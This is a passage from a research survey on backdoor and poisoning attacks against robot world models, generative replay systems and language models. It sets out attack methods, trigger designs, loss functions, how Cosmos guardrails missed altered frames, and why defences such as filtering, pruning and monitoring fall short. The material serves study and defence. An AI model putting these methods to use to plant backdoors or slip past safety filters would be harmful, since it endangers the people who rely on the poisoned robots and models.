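Here v_buyer is the direction the model predicts under the buyer's instruction, and v_attacker is the direction it predicts under the attacker's. If the two match closely enough, the model generates the attacker's video even though the buyer's instruction has not changed. The search uses the buyer's instruction, so the attacker has to know or guess it.

Rathbun and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks. They built scenes that each contained one dangerous object. The robot was supposed to put toys in a gift box, food on a stove, or food on a plate for the microwave. The attacker wanted it to pick up the dangerous object instead, such as a gun in the gift box task or a metal grater in the microwave task.

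They tested a vague instruction ("pick up the toy train") and a specific one ("pick up the blue and red toy train"), each with two camera positions, the familiar one from LIBERO and a slightly different one. For each combination, they made five altered frames and generated four videos from each, then watched all 20 videos and counted those in which the robot did what the attacker wanted. The "no attack" columns show how often this happened with unaltered frames.

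| Object | Unfamiliar camera, vague | Unfamiliar camera, specific | Unfamiliar camera, no attack | Familiar camera, vague | Familiar camera, specific | Familiar camera, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift box: bomb | 20% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Gift box: dynamite | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gift box: gun | 100% | 95% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Stove: oil | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
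| Stove: cardboard | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stove: cereal box | 90% | 65% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Microwave: fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Microwave: knife | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Microwave: grater | 55% | 25% | 0% | 30% | 25% | 0% |

With the unfamiliar camera, the attack's average success rate over the nine objects was 33% for vague instructions and 23% for specific ones. With the familiar camera, the averages were 10% and 4%. For every object, the attack succeeded at least as often with the unfamiliar camera as with the familiar one, and at least as often with the vague instruction as with the specific one.

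This fits the researchers' view that a world model is easiest to manipulate when it is uncertain. It also helps the attacker, because a seller who records the data can choose an unusual camera angle without arousing suspicion. The buyer could reduce the risk by writing detailed instructions, but the gun still worked 95% of the time with the unfamiliar camera.

Rathbun and colleagues also cite the gift-box results as support, because that task was further from the model's training data than the kitchen tasks. Most of the difference in results comes from the gun. The other two gift-box objects never exceeded 20%, while the cereal box reached 90% and the grater 55%.

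The model also has to recognise the object. The attack never worked with dynamite or the fork, and the researchers suggest that this was because the model had seen too little dynamite and the fork was too small.

Each cell is a rough estimate because a single video changes the rate by 5 percentage points. Even if 20 independent videos showed no successes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. These videos were not fully independent, because each altered frame produced four of them.

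### Dangerous actions in harmless-looking videos

In many successful attacks, the dangerous object in the video turned into the one the buyer had asked for. A cheese grater became a steak just before the robot arm picked it up, and a knife became a block of cheese just afterwards. The video appears to show the robot following the instruction, but the arm reaches for the place where the real scene has a grater, so a policy that copied those movements there would pick up the grater.

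This makes the videos hard to check automatically. Rathbun and colleagues gave the vision-language model Qwen3-VL ten videos per object, all showing the robot picking up the dangerous object. It labelled every video correctly for oil and cardboard, but only 60% for the bomb, 50% for the grater, 40% for the knife and 10% for the fork. The researchers therefore labelled the videos in the main tests by hand.

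Failed attacks could still spoil the training data. In some, the model replaced the scene with another, or a piece of chicken appeared from nowhere in the robot's gripper. The robot in these videos neither did what the attacker wanted nor completed the buyer's task. A filter for flawed attempts, like the one in GR00T-Dreams, might remove many of them. It might also catch a grater that becomes a steak, since real objects don't change that way, but Rathbun and colleagues did not test such a filter.

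### No robot policy trained on the hijacked videos

Rathbun and colleagues had hoped to train a VLA model on the generated videos, but the videos were not good enough. Even convincing videos sometimes showed the robot grasping objects in impossible ways. The inverse dynamics model estimated actions accurately on LIBERO's own recordings but made much larger errors on the new scenes, even though the robot and camera setup were the same. The researchers think this is mainly because they used a world model with a single camera view instead of several.

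Visual prompt hijacking is a proof of concept, because the experiments show that altered frames can change the generated video, but not that a robot would learn the dangerous behaviour. It is also unclear whether a policy trained on such videos would always behave dangerously, or only when it saw a similarly altered frame, as with a backdoor.

Better world models could remove this obstacle for both the attacker and the buyer. Docca reports that GR00T 2, a newer robot model built on Cosmos, succeeded 71% of the time across 50 tasks after one demonstration per task. This result does not show that an attacker could now poison a policy through Cosmos videos, but the poor results with Cosmos-Predict 2.5 are no reason to rule this out.

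### Visual transition hijacking

The second attack, which the paper calls visual transition hijacking, targets action-conditioned world models. The attacker chooses an action and alters a starting frame so that the model predicts sensible results if the agent takes that action first, and noisy or meaningless ones otherwise.

A policy that trains inside the world model learns to prefer the attacker's action because the others lead nowhere. The attacker does not need to change the rewards. Rathbun and colleagues used rewards that depend on the distance d between the predicted state and the goal. As they describe it, the reward is

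R = max(0, d_best − d) + c · [d ≤ ε]

where d_best is the shortest distance so far in that attempt. The first term rewards progress, and the second adds a bonus c when the agent comes within ε of the goal. If the predictions collapse, the agent cannot make progress or earn the bonus. The formula printed in the paper has min instead of max, which would penalise moving away from the goal rather than reward progress, but both versions favour the attacker's action.

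Most training attempts begin with a normal frame, and the policy learns its task from these. It learns to take the attacker's action only from the attempts that begin with an altered frame, so the alteration becomes a backdoor trigger.

### A backdoor in a policy trained inside DINO-WM

Rathbun and colleagues tested the complete attack in DINO-WM, a world model with about 500 million parameters. DINO-WM predicts the features that a fixed image network, DINOv2, would extract from the next frame, rather than the frame itself. The task, Single Wall, has two action dimensions, and the attacker's action was 1 in both.

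The researchers altered 5% of the starting states and trained policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. For comparison, they trained other policies without altered states, with five runs in each group. They then tested all the policies in the task's original simulator, which the attack had not changed.

An attack counted as successful when the trigger was present and the policy's action was within 0.2 of the attacker's chosen action in both dimensions. If actions range from −1 to 1, a random policy would do this about 1% of the time. The attack succeeded much more often on poisoned policies than on unpoisoned ones, and the poisoned policies' actions were closer in direction to the attacker's. Without the trigger, both groups did equally well at the task, so a buyer running ordinary tests on a poisoned policy would see no difference in performance.

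Rathbun and colleagues describe this as the first backdoor planted in a reinforcement learning policy solely by manipulating a world model. The demonstration covers one simple task, and the "real" environment was itself a simulator. An attacker would also have to get the trigger into a working robot's camera images, and none of the tests used a physical object as the trigger.

DINO-WM was designed for planning, not for training policies, and its predictions can mislead an agent even without an attacker. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) examined planners that search for a sequence of actions with a good predicted result. Some of the plans were in effect adversarial examples: the world model predicted they would succeed, but they failed in the environment. Any method that searches a world model for high rewards may find the model's errors, and transition hijacking lets the attacker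 influence where those errors are.

### Transition hijacking in other world models

Rathbun and colleagues also tried the attack on the action-conditioned version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5, using real robot recordings from the DROID dataset. They compared videos generated from clean and altered frames. As intended, the two videos were more alike when the robot's action was closer to the attacker's. They did not train a policy on these predictions, so the test shows only that the first part of the attack works on a larger model.

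The world model r2Dreamer was much harder to attack. It produced a believable sequence even when the starting image was pure noise, so the attacker could not make its predictions collapse. Rathbun and colleagues attribute this to a separate part of the model that predicts how states change and keeps those predictions close to the training data. The basic attack only moved the agent to a different valid state, which could be better or worse than the original.

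They therefore used r2Dreamer's critic, the part that estimates how much future reward a state will bring. To the original attack loss they added

V(state after another action) − V(state after the attacker's action)

where V is the critic's estimate. Minimising this makes the attacker's action lead to states that look better than the alternatives. The attack then worked on two simple control tasks, but it required altering 25% of the starting states. With the trigger present, the average error relative to the attacker's action fell from 0.49 to 0.08 on one task and from 1.41 to 0.51 on the other. Performance without the trigger did not fall on either task.

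*BadWorld* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2026) separately confirms that small changes to an image can disrupt a world model. Almost invisible changes to the single image from which such models generate interactive video caused the later frames to degrade badly, whatever the user did. A policy could not learn a particular action from this, because every action has the same bad result. Transition hijacking is harder for the attacker because it has to leave the predictions for one action intact.

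### How the existing guardrails did

NVIDIA supplies Cosmos with safety filters, which it describes on its *cosmos3-nano-reasoner* page. Before generation, one filter searches the instruction for banned words, and a language model checks it for harmful content such as violence or weapons. Another model then rewrites the instruction. After generation, a classifier checks the video for unsafe content, and another filter blurs faces. The page does not mention any check of the starting frame, which both hijacking methods alter.

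Rathbun and colleagues turned these guardrails on and first asked Cosmos-Predict 2.5 directly for dangerous actions. The guardrails allowed even the instruction "pick up the handgun". They then repeated the prompt hijacking attacks, and the guardrails neither detected the altered frames nor blocked the dangerous videos. Some of these videos were visibly degraded or had objects appearing out of nowhere. The researchers call the results preliminary and give no success rates.

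They suspect that the guardrails are mainly there to stop nonsensical videos, but NVIDIA's description is almost entirely about harmful content. A more likely explanation for the kitchen tasks is that the filters check for the wrong kind of harm. A video of a robot arm putting a grater on a plate contains no violence or crime, and is dangerous only because someone will put the plate in a microwave. This does not explain the handgun, because the language model is supposed to detect weapons.

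NVIDIA's testers look for harmless instructions that produce unsafe videos, and the company calls this the hardest category to test. Attackers who use visual prompt hijacking produce such cases deliberately. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) found that existing safety tests for video models cover a narrow range of problems, such as crime, hate and privacy violations, and that robots need broader tests.

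Rathbun and colleagues propose a guardrail that compares the generated video with the instruction, but they expect it will be hard to keep false alarms low. The guardrail could also miss the grater that turns into a steak, because the finished video seems to match the instruction. It might work better if it also checked which object was originally where the arm reached.

Another possible defense is to reject frames that the world model predicts poorly. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) used this method to protect driving agents from faulty sensors in simulation, and it also made the world models Cosmos and DreamerV3 more stable. The tests used random noise, not deliberate attacks. An attacker with full access to the world model could search for changes that would not trigger rejection. The method also cannot screen a starting frame, because there are no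 earlier frames from which to predict it.

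## Backdoors inside the world model itself

Rathbun and colleagues altered the frames given to a world model but not its weights. An attacker who supplies the world model, or part of its training data, can build false predictions into the weights. The agent then acts on those predictions even though nobody has tampered with its policy.

### How an agent uses a world model

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to decide what to do. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanWorld*, describe the process in equations that simplify to

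z₀ = e(observations so far)

zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, aₖ), rₖ = R(zₖ, aₖ)

The encoder e compresses what the agent has seen into a latent state z₀. The dynamics model f predicts the next latent state for a possible action, and R predicts the reward. The agent can repeat the second line to predict a series of future states, called a rollout, without acting.

A planning agent, such as TD-MPC2, simulates many action sequences and scores each by its predicted rewards. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. DreamerV3 instead trains a policy, called the actor, on simulated rollouts. Once trained, the actor chooses actions from the latent state without searching.

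A backdoor in the encoder, the dynamics model or the reward model can cause false predictions. The planner or actor then works correctly from wrong information, so checking its code or weights would not reveal the attack.

### A sound search with a wrong result

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions whose true values, meaning the total reward that follows each, are 1.0 and 0.6. A backdoored world model adds 0.5 to its estimate of the second action's value whenever the trigger is in view.

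| | First action | Second action | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.0 | 0.6 | First |
| Model's scores without the trigger | 1.0 | 0.6 | First |
| Model's scores with the trigger | 1.0 | 1.1 | Second |

The planner correctly picks the action with the highest score and loses 0.4. A longer search would not help, because 1.1 is the highest score. The attacker only has to reverse the ranking of the two actions, by adding more than 0.4 to the worse one's score.

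Errors can also build up within a rollout, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. If every step adds an error of 0.1 and increases the existing error by 20%, the prediction is off by 0.10 after one step, 0.22 after two and 0.36 after three. Replanning removes this accumulated error, since the agent starts its next rollout from a real observation.

Replanning is less effective against a backdoor. If the trigger disappears after one step, the next plan uses correct scores and the total loss is 0.4, but if it stays for ten steps and the agent faces the same choice each time, the total loss is 4.0. A new observation does not help if the encoder encodes it incorrectly. The agent must also continue from the state the wrong action left it in. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this effect from the build-up of error inside a rollout.

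### TrojanWorld: an object in front of the camera

In TrojanWorld, the attacker is a supplier who trains a complete agent, then retrains its world model to add a backdoor, leaving the actor or planner unchanged. The trigger is an object in the scene, a magenta sphere in the experiments. The attacker decides when it appears but cannot edit the camera images.

The retraining minimises

L = L_model + L_clean + λ₁ · L_action + λ₂ · L_after

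L_model is the ordinary training loss. L_clean keeps the agent's decisions the same when the trigger has not appeared. L_action pushes the agent towards the attacker's action while the trigger is visible, and L_after does the same in the steps after the trigger disappears.

For an actor, L_action is the squared distance between the actor's action and the attacker's. The actor is frozen, so training can reduce this distance only by changing the latent state that the actor receives. For a planner, it is

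L_action = average of max(0, η + G(b) − G(a*))

Here G is the model's score for a plan, a* is the attacker's action, b is a strong alternative and η is a margin. With η = 0.1, the loss in the two-action example starts at 0.1 + 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.5 and reaches zero when the second action scores 1.1.

For comparison, Huang and colleagues tried raising only the predicted reward for the attacker's action. This had little effect on DreamerV3, presumably because the actor no longer uses predicted rewards once it is trained.

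They tested the full attack on simulated tasks such as walking and opening a drawer. The trigger appeared halfway through each episode and stayed for about 16% of it. In the table, an action error of 0 means the agent did exactly what the attacker wanted, and unpoisoned agents scored between 0.75 and 1.2. Performance loss is the drop in return (total reward) or task success caused by the trigger. The ranges cover three or four sets of tasks.

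| Agent | Action error, trigger visible | Action error, trigger gone | Performance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 (actor) | 0.03–0.32 | 0.02–0.31 | 45–55% |
| R2-Dreamer (actor) | 0.03–0.32 | 0.01–0.38 | 47–90% |
| TD-MPC2 (planner) | 0.09–0.42 | 0.70–0.98 | 6–45% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents achieved at least 98.8% of the unpoisoned agents' return. Each result comes from only ten episodes per task, so small differences are unreliable.

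The two actor-based agents carry a memory from step to step, and the attack persists in it. TD-MPC2 plans from a few recent frames and recovers once the trigger is no longer in them. On the Finger Spin task, TD-MPC2 lost 18% of its return when the trigger was visible for 16% of the episode, and 99.8% when it was visible throughout. DreamerV3 lost 50% on the same task, about everything it could have earned after the trigger appeared. It lost only 21% when trained without L_after, which suggests that the persistence comes largely from L_after training the attack to last.

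The sphere still triggered the backdoor when it was 2 cm away from its position in training. The move raised R2-Dreamer's action error on the drawer task from 0.31 to between 0.36 and 0.51, and the agent still lost at least two-thirds of its success rate. Huang and colleagues did not test real cameras or changes in lighting.

### When the World Lies: a backdoor that survives clean training

A TrojanWorld supplier knows the exact actor that will use the world model. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage. Its attacker releases only a world model and knows the type of controller the victim will use, but not the victim's rewards or goals. The victim trains a new actor on clean data, or runs a planner, and never sees the trigger beforehand. The trigger is usually a red patch added to the camera image.

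To attack an actor, the attacker chooses an ordinary latent state z*, called the anchor, and an action a*. The poisoned world model learns four rules:

- e(image with trigger) ≈ z*, so the trigger always leads to the anchor.
- f(z*, a*) ≈ z*, so the attacker's action keeps the agent there.
- f(z*, any other action) ≈ z_trap, so every other action leads to a trap state.
- f(z_trap, any action) ≈ z_trap, so the agent cannot leave the trap.

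While training on imagined rollouts, the victim's actor sometimes comes near the anchor and learns that only a* avoids the trap. When the trigger later appears, the encoder maps the observation to the anchor, and the actor chooses a*. Because the attacker changes latent states and dynamics but not rewards, the method relies on the victim's own reward model giving the trap a low value.

A planner has no actor to train, so during poisoning the attacker simulates the planner's search and adjusts the world model until the search selects the attacker's target action, a*. Without this step, the similarity between the planner's action and a* fell from 0.95 to 0.14, where 1 means the two actions point in the same direction.

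The table gives success rates for the planner and returns for the actor.

| Task | Unpoisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Similarity to attacker's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (planner) | 81% | 78% | 11% | 0.95 |
| TwoRoom (planner) | 88% | 87% | 29% | 0.89 |
| PushT (planner) | 90% | 82% | 1% | 0.88 |
| Cube (planner) | 72% | 67% | 25% | 0.69 |
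| Walker walk (actor) | 958 | 961 | 42 | 1.00 |
| Cheetah run (actor) | 874 | 861 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Quadruped walk (actor) | 697 | 519 | 209 | 0.95 |
| Walker run (actor) | 491 | 445 | 40 | 0.33 |

In the Walker run task, the attacker had prepared the model for walking, but the victim trained the actor to run. Four of the six joints followed the attacker's action and two did the opposite, which was still enough to ruin the run.

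The patch itself caused some of the damage on Reacher, where it lowered an unpoisoned model's success rate from 81% to 52%. It had much less effect on the other tasks, and it never steered an unpoisoned model towards the attacker's action.

Unlike TrojanWorld, this backdoor stops when the trigger disappears. In a test on Reacher, the similarity was 0.02 before the trigger, 0.88 during it and 0.06 afterwards, and the arm then completed its task. The attacker had not trained the model to continue the behaviour.

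Ordinary checks would often miss the backdoor. Riaño and colleagues compared four poisoned world models with seven clean ones on prediction and reconstruction quality, and three of the four poisoned models fell within the normal range. Good predictions are also weak evidence that a model is safe to plan with. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes an experiment in which changing only the last layer of a dynamics model made a simulated controller much worse at balancing a pole, without worsening the model's fit to validation data.

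### Poisoning only the fine-tuning data

An attacker with no access to a world model's weights can still corrupt its training data. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers a developer who regularly fine-tunes a world model on recordings from a robot. Each recorded transition contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The attacker changes only the next state, in at most 10% of 5,000 transitions. The attack, called SWAAP, has no trigger and is designed to make the agent perform worse in general.

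The attacker first searches for a harmful world model that makes the planner choose badly but stays close to the real dynamics. The second step is to find altered next states that move ordinary fine-tuning towards the harmful model, by minimising

(1 − α) · (1 − cos(g_poisoned, g_target)) + α · Σ(‖s̃′ − s′‖ − ‖f(s, a) − s′‖)²

The first part aligns the training gradient from the poisoned data with the gradient that leads to the harmful model. The second part, where s′ is the true next state and s̃′ the altered one, makes each alteration about as large as the clean model's normal prediction error, so the altered data do not look unusual. In the main tests, the attacker knew the victim's exact model.

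Across twelve tasks, the poison lowered returns by between 4% and 25%. Searching for a harmful model did not always make the attack stronger. On a pushing task, a version of the attack aimed at a randomly altered model lowered the return by 17%, compared with 8% for SWAAP, and on a cube-stacking task it did slightly more damage than SWAAP.

Hu and colleagues also varied the amount of poison on a simulated walking task.

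| Altered transitions among 5,000 | Average return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 866 |
| 50 (1%) | 844 |
| 250 (5%) | 739 |
| 500 (10%) | 521 |
| 1,000 (20%) | 317 |
| 1,500 (30%) | 242 |

The main experiment gave a return of 775 for the same task with 10% poison because it set a stricter limit on how far the model could deviate. Results also varied widely between episodes. Adding clean data helped only partly. With 500 altered transitions among 25,000 (2%), the return was 679, lower than with 250 among 5,000 (5%).

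Triggered examples made up 30% of the data in TrojanWorld's second training stage, but an attacker who runs the training has little reason to use fewer. A backdoor can also work when the attacker poisons only a small share of the data and has no control over training. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned 5% of the video clips used to fine-tune a world model for driving. They added a delivery rider to the first half of each poisoned clip and left the second half unchanged, so the model learned to predict that the rider would vanish. In 86% of the triggered tests, the model predicted an empty road and the driving module also chose to continue, although that module had learned from correct driving data. The tests evaluated only planned routes and did not use a moving car.

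### Filtering the data and repairing the model

Hu and colleagues tested two data defences that look for transitions a clean model predicts badly. The first adds up unusual errors along each recording. It scored 0.51 and 0.52 on two tasks, where 0.5 is guessing. On one of those tasks, it scored 0.86 when the attacker made little effort to hide. The second, TRIM, discards the transitions with the largest errors during training. It made the attack more damaging, lowering the return on the walking task from 521 to 183. Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM discarded clean data and kept the poisoned data, which had errors of normal size.

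Repairing a backdoored model was not much more successful. Huang and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning to DreamerV3 on Finger Spin, which reduced the performance loss from 50% to 28%. The agent recovered better once the trigger was gone, but while the trigger was visible it still followed the attacker's action almost exactly. Neural Cleanse had almost no effect. SHINE, which retrains an agent to rely less on suspicious features, lowered the ordinary return by a third and left the attack intact.

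Riaño and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean data. On Reacher, the share of triggered steps that closely followed the attacker's action fell from 95% to 39%, but the success rate with the trigger was still only 8%. On Walker walk, every triggered step still followed the attacker's action. Clean images do not contain the patch, so training on them does little to change how the encoder responds to the patch. Much stronger fine-tuning removed the backdoor but reduced the return without the trigger from 961 to 648, and with little clean data it ruined the model.

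A test called STRIP looks for the trigger while the agent is running. It blends each camera image with several clean ones and checks whether the result stays suspiciously constant. Applied to the encoder, it separated triggered from clean images perfectly, but its score fell to 0.49 when the attacker trained the backdoor to switch off in blended images.

### Comparing predictions with what happens next

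A world model makes predictions that the agent can soon check. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, measured the average error over 16 predicted steps:

error = (1/16) · Σ |predicted observation − actual observation|

With DreamerV3, the error rose when simulated gravity was increased by 50%, a robot arm's elbow joint was altered, or a real quadcopter was hit with a broomstick. Some other changes had effects too small to distinguish from noise. The experiments did not include attacks.

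In the two-action example, the agent expects 1.1 and receives 0.6, so the check would show an error of 0.5. But Riaño and colleagues point out that a planner can make this comparison only after it has taken the first bad action. An actor training on imagined rollouts has no real observation to compare with. For SWAAP, Hu and colleagues found that the relative prediction error during use rose only from 0.092 to 0.110 on the walking task, but from 0.080 to 0.171 on the pushing task. Monitoring would be more likely to detect the attack on the pushing task.

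The check also covers only the action that the agent takes. Suppose the triggered model subtracts 0.5 from the first action's score instead of adding it to the second's. The scores are then 0.5 and 0.6, so the planner chooses the second action, and the result matches the predicted 0.6. The check finds no error because the false prediction was about the action not taken.

The anchor method of Riaño and colleagues could defeat the check in another way if the agent compares latent states. The model predicts that the attacker's action will lead back to the anchor, and the encoder maps the next triggered image to the anchor too. The predicted and encoded states would match for as long as the trigger stayed in view, and only its first appearance would cause a mismatch. Comparing predicted images with real ones might work better, but nobody has tested either version against this backdoor.

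An alarm does not identify the cause, because a delayed sensor reading or an action that the robot did not carry out as commanded can produce the same mismatch, as Wang and colleagues note. The agent must also respond to the alarm. Domberg and Schildbach suggest an emergency stop, which is easier for a robot arm than for a quadcopter in the air.

### Using several world models

A planner can use an ensemble of separately trained models and avoid actions for which their predictions differ. None of the groups that built TrojanWorld, the anchor attack and SWAAP reported testing an ensemble as a defence. Wang and colleagues list several methods that make planners cautious where predictions are uncertain, but they also cite evidence that the uncertainty estimates can be too unreliable to help.

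Whether an ensemble would help depends on where its members come from. If one of five models has the backdoor, the second action's average score in the example is (1.1 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 0.7, and the planner correctly chooses the first action. If all five learned from the same poisoned recordings, they could all give the second action 1.1, and their scores would show no disagreement.

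## Poison passed on through generated training data: generative replay and language models

Models that learn from the same poisoned recordings can all have the same fault. A fault can also pass from one model to the next when each model trains on data that an earlier one generated. By then, the developer may have deleted the original poisoned recordings, but that does not remove the fault.

Generated training data can pass on poison in generative replay, where a classifier relearns old tasks from generated examples, and in language models that train on text from other language models.

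### How generative replay works

A team that uses generative replay trains a generator on each task's data, then deletes the data to save storage or protect privacy. While the classifier learns task t, its training set is

Dₜ ∪ S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₜ₋₁

Here Dₜ is the real data for the current task, and each S is a set of images and labels from the generator for an earlier task. Each generator is the only record of its task, so if it produces bad examples, the team has no originals to compare them with.

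### An attack that makes a classifier forget

Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, poisoned the data of the current task so that the classifier would lose that task later. They set three objectives:

- After the classifier has moved on, it does badly on ordinary images from the poisoned task, despite the replay.
- While the classifier is learning the task, its accuracy on that task stays high, so nobody becomes suspicious.
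- The poison survives defences that check the data or the classifier.

The attacker can change some images and labels in the current task, but cannot access the victim's generator, classifier or replayed images, and does not know what the later tasks will be.

Wrong labels alone do not meet the second objective. When Kang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in a set of handwritten digits, accuracy on the current task fell below 20% from the second task onwards. They therefore added a trigger to every mislabelled image. The trigger is a faint pattern that a small network computes from the image itself, so it differs from image to image. The classifier learns to mislabel only images with such a pattern and stays accurate on ordinary ones.

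The generator trains on the same poisoned data, but it has trouble reproducing a trigger pattern that depends on the image in a complicated way. It therefore keeps the wrong labels but loses most of the triggers. Suppose the attacker adds a trigger to a handwritten 0 and labels it "1". The generator later produces 0s without the trigger, also labelled "1". The classifier trains on these during the next task and learns to classify ordinary 0s as 1s, so the attacker doesn't need to add a trigger to test images.

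A perfect generator would defeat this attack because it would reproduce the trigger together with the wrong label, and the classifier would still misclassify only triggered images.

### How much the classifiers forgot

In the main tests, 25% of the training images had a trigger and a wrong label. Another 15% had a trigger made for a different image but kept their correct label, which taught the classifier to respond only when the trigger matched the image. The attacker altered about 40% of the data in total, far more than in most of the poisoning experiments on image generators.

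On handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each, accuracy on earlier tasks dropped to 0% without replay and stayed high with clean replay. With poisoned replay, it fell to about 25%, while accuracy on the current task stayed near 100%. On CIFAR-10, split the same way, poisoning removed all the benefit of replay, and accuracy on earlier tasks fell to 0%.

Another test had only two tasks, classifying pictures of clothing and then digits. After the classifier had learned the digits, its accuracy on clothing was 14% without replay, 66% with clean replay and 17% with poisoned replay. The generator used for replay was a GAN. With a variational autoencoder, another older type of generator, accuracy with poisoned replay was 27%.

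Poisoning fewer images did less damage. On the digits, accuracy on earlier tasks fell to 30% when 15% of the images had a trigger and a wrong label, but stayed above 70% when only 5% did. In a separate test at 5%, however, accuracy fell from 90% to 35%, even though the attacker had prepared the poison on a different type of classifier from the victim's, which should have weakened the attack. The damage done by a small share of poisoned images evidently depends on other details of the set-up.

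### What the generator kept and what it lost

Kang and colleagues checked their explanation by counting triggers in the generated digits. When 90% of the training images had the varying trigger, only 40% of the generated images did. A fixed white square appeared at almost the same rate as in the training data. They also trained new classifiers on generated images. The white square still fooled these classifiers every time, and the varying trigger never did.

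The link between a trigger and its image makes the trigger hard for a GAN to copy. Variety alone does not, since a GAN easily reproduced squares, triangles and circles that appeared in random colours and positions. Diffusion models may have the same difficulty to a lesser degree, because the COMBAT trigger, which also varies with the image, lost some of its strength in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

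A separate digit classifier disagreed with the labels of 24% of the generated images, close to the 25% of training labels that were wrong. This suggests that the wrong labels survived almost completely, but the match may be partly a coincidence. Each task contains two digits, so if the attacker swaps labels within a task, most disagreements should be between those two digits, such as 0 and 1. These pairs account for only about 5 of the 24 percentage points. Some of the most common disagreements were between digits from different tasks, such as 5 and 6 or 7 and 9, which suggests that many images were malformed. Kang and colleagues also noticed that the poisoned generator tended to turn the triggers into random noise. Poor images may therefore cause some of the forgetting that the researchers attribute to wrong labels.

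The noise also made the poison harder to filter. An outlier detector easily removed clean digits with flipped labels but helped only a little with the replayed images. Accuracy on earlier tasks still fell below 50% on the digits and to almost 0% on CIFAR-10. Kang and colleagues did not test Neural Cleanse, because earlier work had shown that it rarely finds triggers that change with the image.

### Replay attacks and defences since then

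Kang and colleagues describe their attack as the first to promote forgetting through poisoning, but *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) had already used a backdoor attack to make systems with generative replay forget chosen tasks by poisoning 1% of the data. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues note in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) that backdoor attacks also need access to the data at test time. Kang and colleagues' attack causes mistakes on ordinary images.

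Poison can also erase a task that ended before the attack began. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, poisoned the last two of five tasks to make a classifier with generative replay forget the first. Their simpler method adds images from the first task with wrong labels. The PACOL method keeps all labels correct and makes small changes to images from the current task, chosen to minimise

distance(∇L(altered current images, correct labels), ∇L(old images, wrong labels))

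PACOL's altered images push the classifier's weights in nearly the same direction as mislabelled old images would. With 1% poison, wrong labels reduced accuracy on the first pair of digits from 87% to 23%, while PACOL reduced it to about 72%. On CIFAR-10, 1% of either poison reduced accuracy only from 78% to about 77%.

PACOL is weaker but harder to detect. In a test on rotated digits, the best outlier filter found 98% of the mislabelled images at its most aggressive setting, while no filter found more than 18% of PACOL's.

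Replay can also pass on accidental mistakes. *When Generator Replay Degrades* (2026) describes this in systems that several organisations train together. If the shared model learns one task badly, the generator produces poor examples of it, and later training repeats them. The paper proposes storing compact summaries of each class instead of generating images. Attackers can also exploit joint training. In *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026), malicious participants relabel images of one class so that the shared generator produces images of that class when someone requests another.

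Defences have developed more slowly. Pawlak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that continual learning had no off-the-shelf defence against poisoning. They propose saving the model before each task, checking afterwards whether its internal activations have changed unusually, and restoring the saved version if they have. They designed this for methods without replay. A team using replay would also have to restore the generator and, ideally, check the generated images before deleting the real ones.

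*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does not use replay. The system adds a separate module for each task and then freezes it. Before training, it divides each class's images into two clusters and usually treats the tighter cluster as suspicious, because images with a shared trigger tend to resemble one another. The image-dependent triggers of Kang and colleagues may not form such a cluster. Lin and colleagues also warn that a backdoor is hard to remove once it gets into a frozen module.

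### Why ordinary poison rarely spreads between language models

Developers often train a language model on answers written by another model. Suppose one developer trains an upstream model on poisoned text, and another developer sends that model many ordinary questions and trains a downstream model on the answers. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether the poison reaches the downstream model.

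They poisoned 2% of the examples used to fine-tune Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Some of the poison targeted a particular topic, teaching the model a hostile opinion of a politician, a false value for the mathematical constant e, or the claim that one technology company is the best. The rest planted backdoors that, when triggered, made the model answer harmful requests, respond negatively or refuse to help.

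Ordinary poison often worked on the upstream model but rarely appeared in its answers to clean questions. The attack that planted a false value of e succeeded 100% of the time upstream, but only 0.22% of the generated answers contained that value. BadNets-style backdoors succeeded 86% to 100% of the time and appeared in at most 0.15% of answers. Liang and colleagues summarise the rate of appearance as below 0.1%, but several of their results are higher, up to 1.1%.

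The poison seldom appears in the generated data because ordinary questions rarely touch on it. Liang and colleagues examined 4.3 million questions from three public datasets and found that at most 0.24% of those in any dataset concerned a poisoned topic. They argue that even if 40% of an upstream model's training data were poisoned, the model would pass on little of the poison, because the downstream developer chooses the questions. Eidolon faces the same obstacle with image generators, because someone has to type the trigger word.

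### Hiding the poison inside ordinary answers

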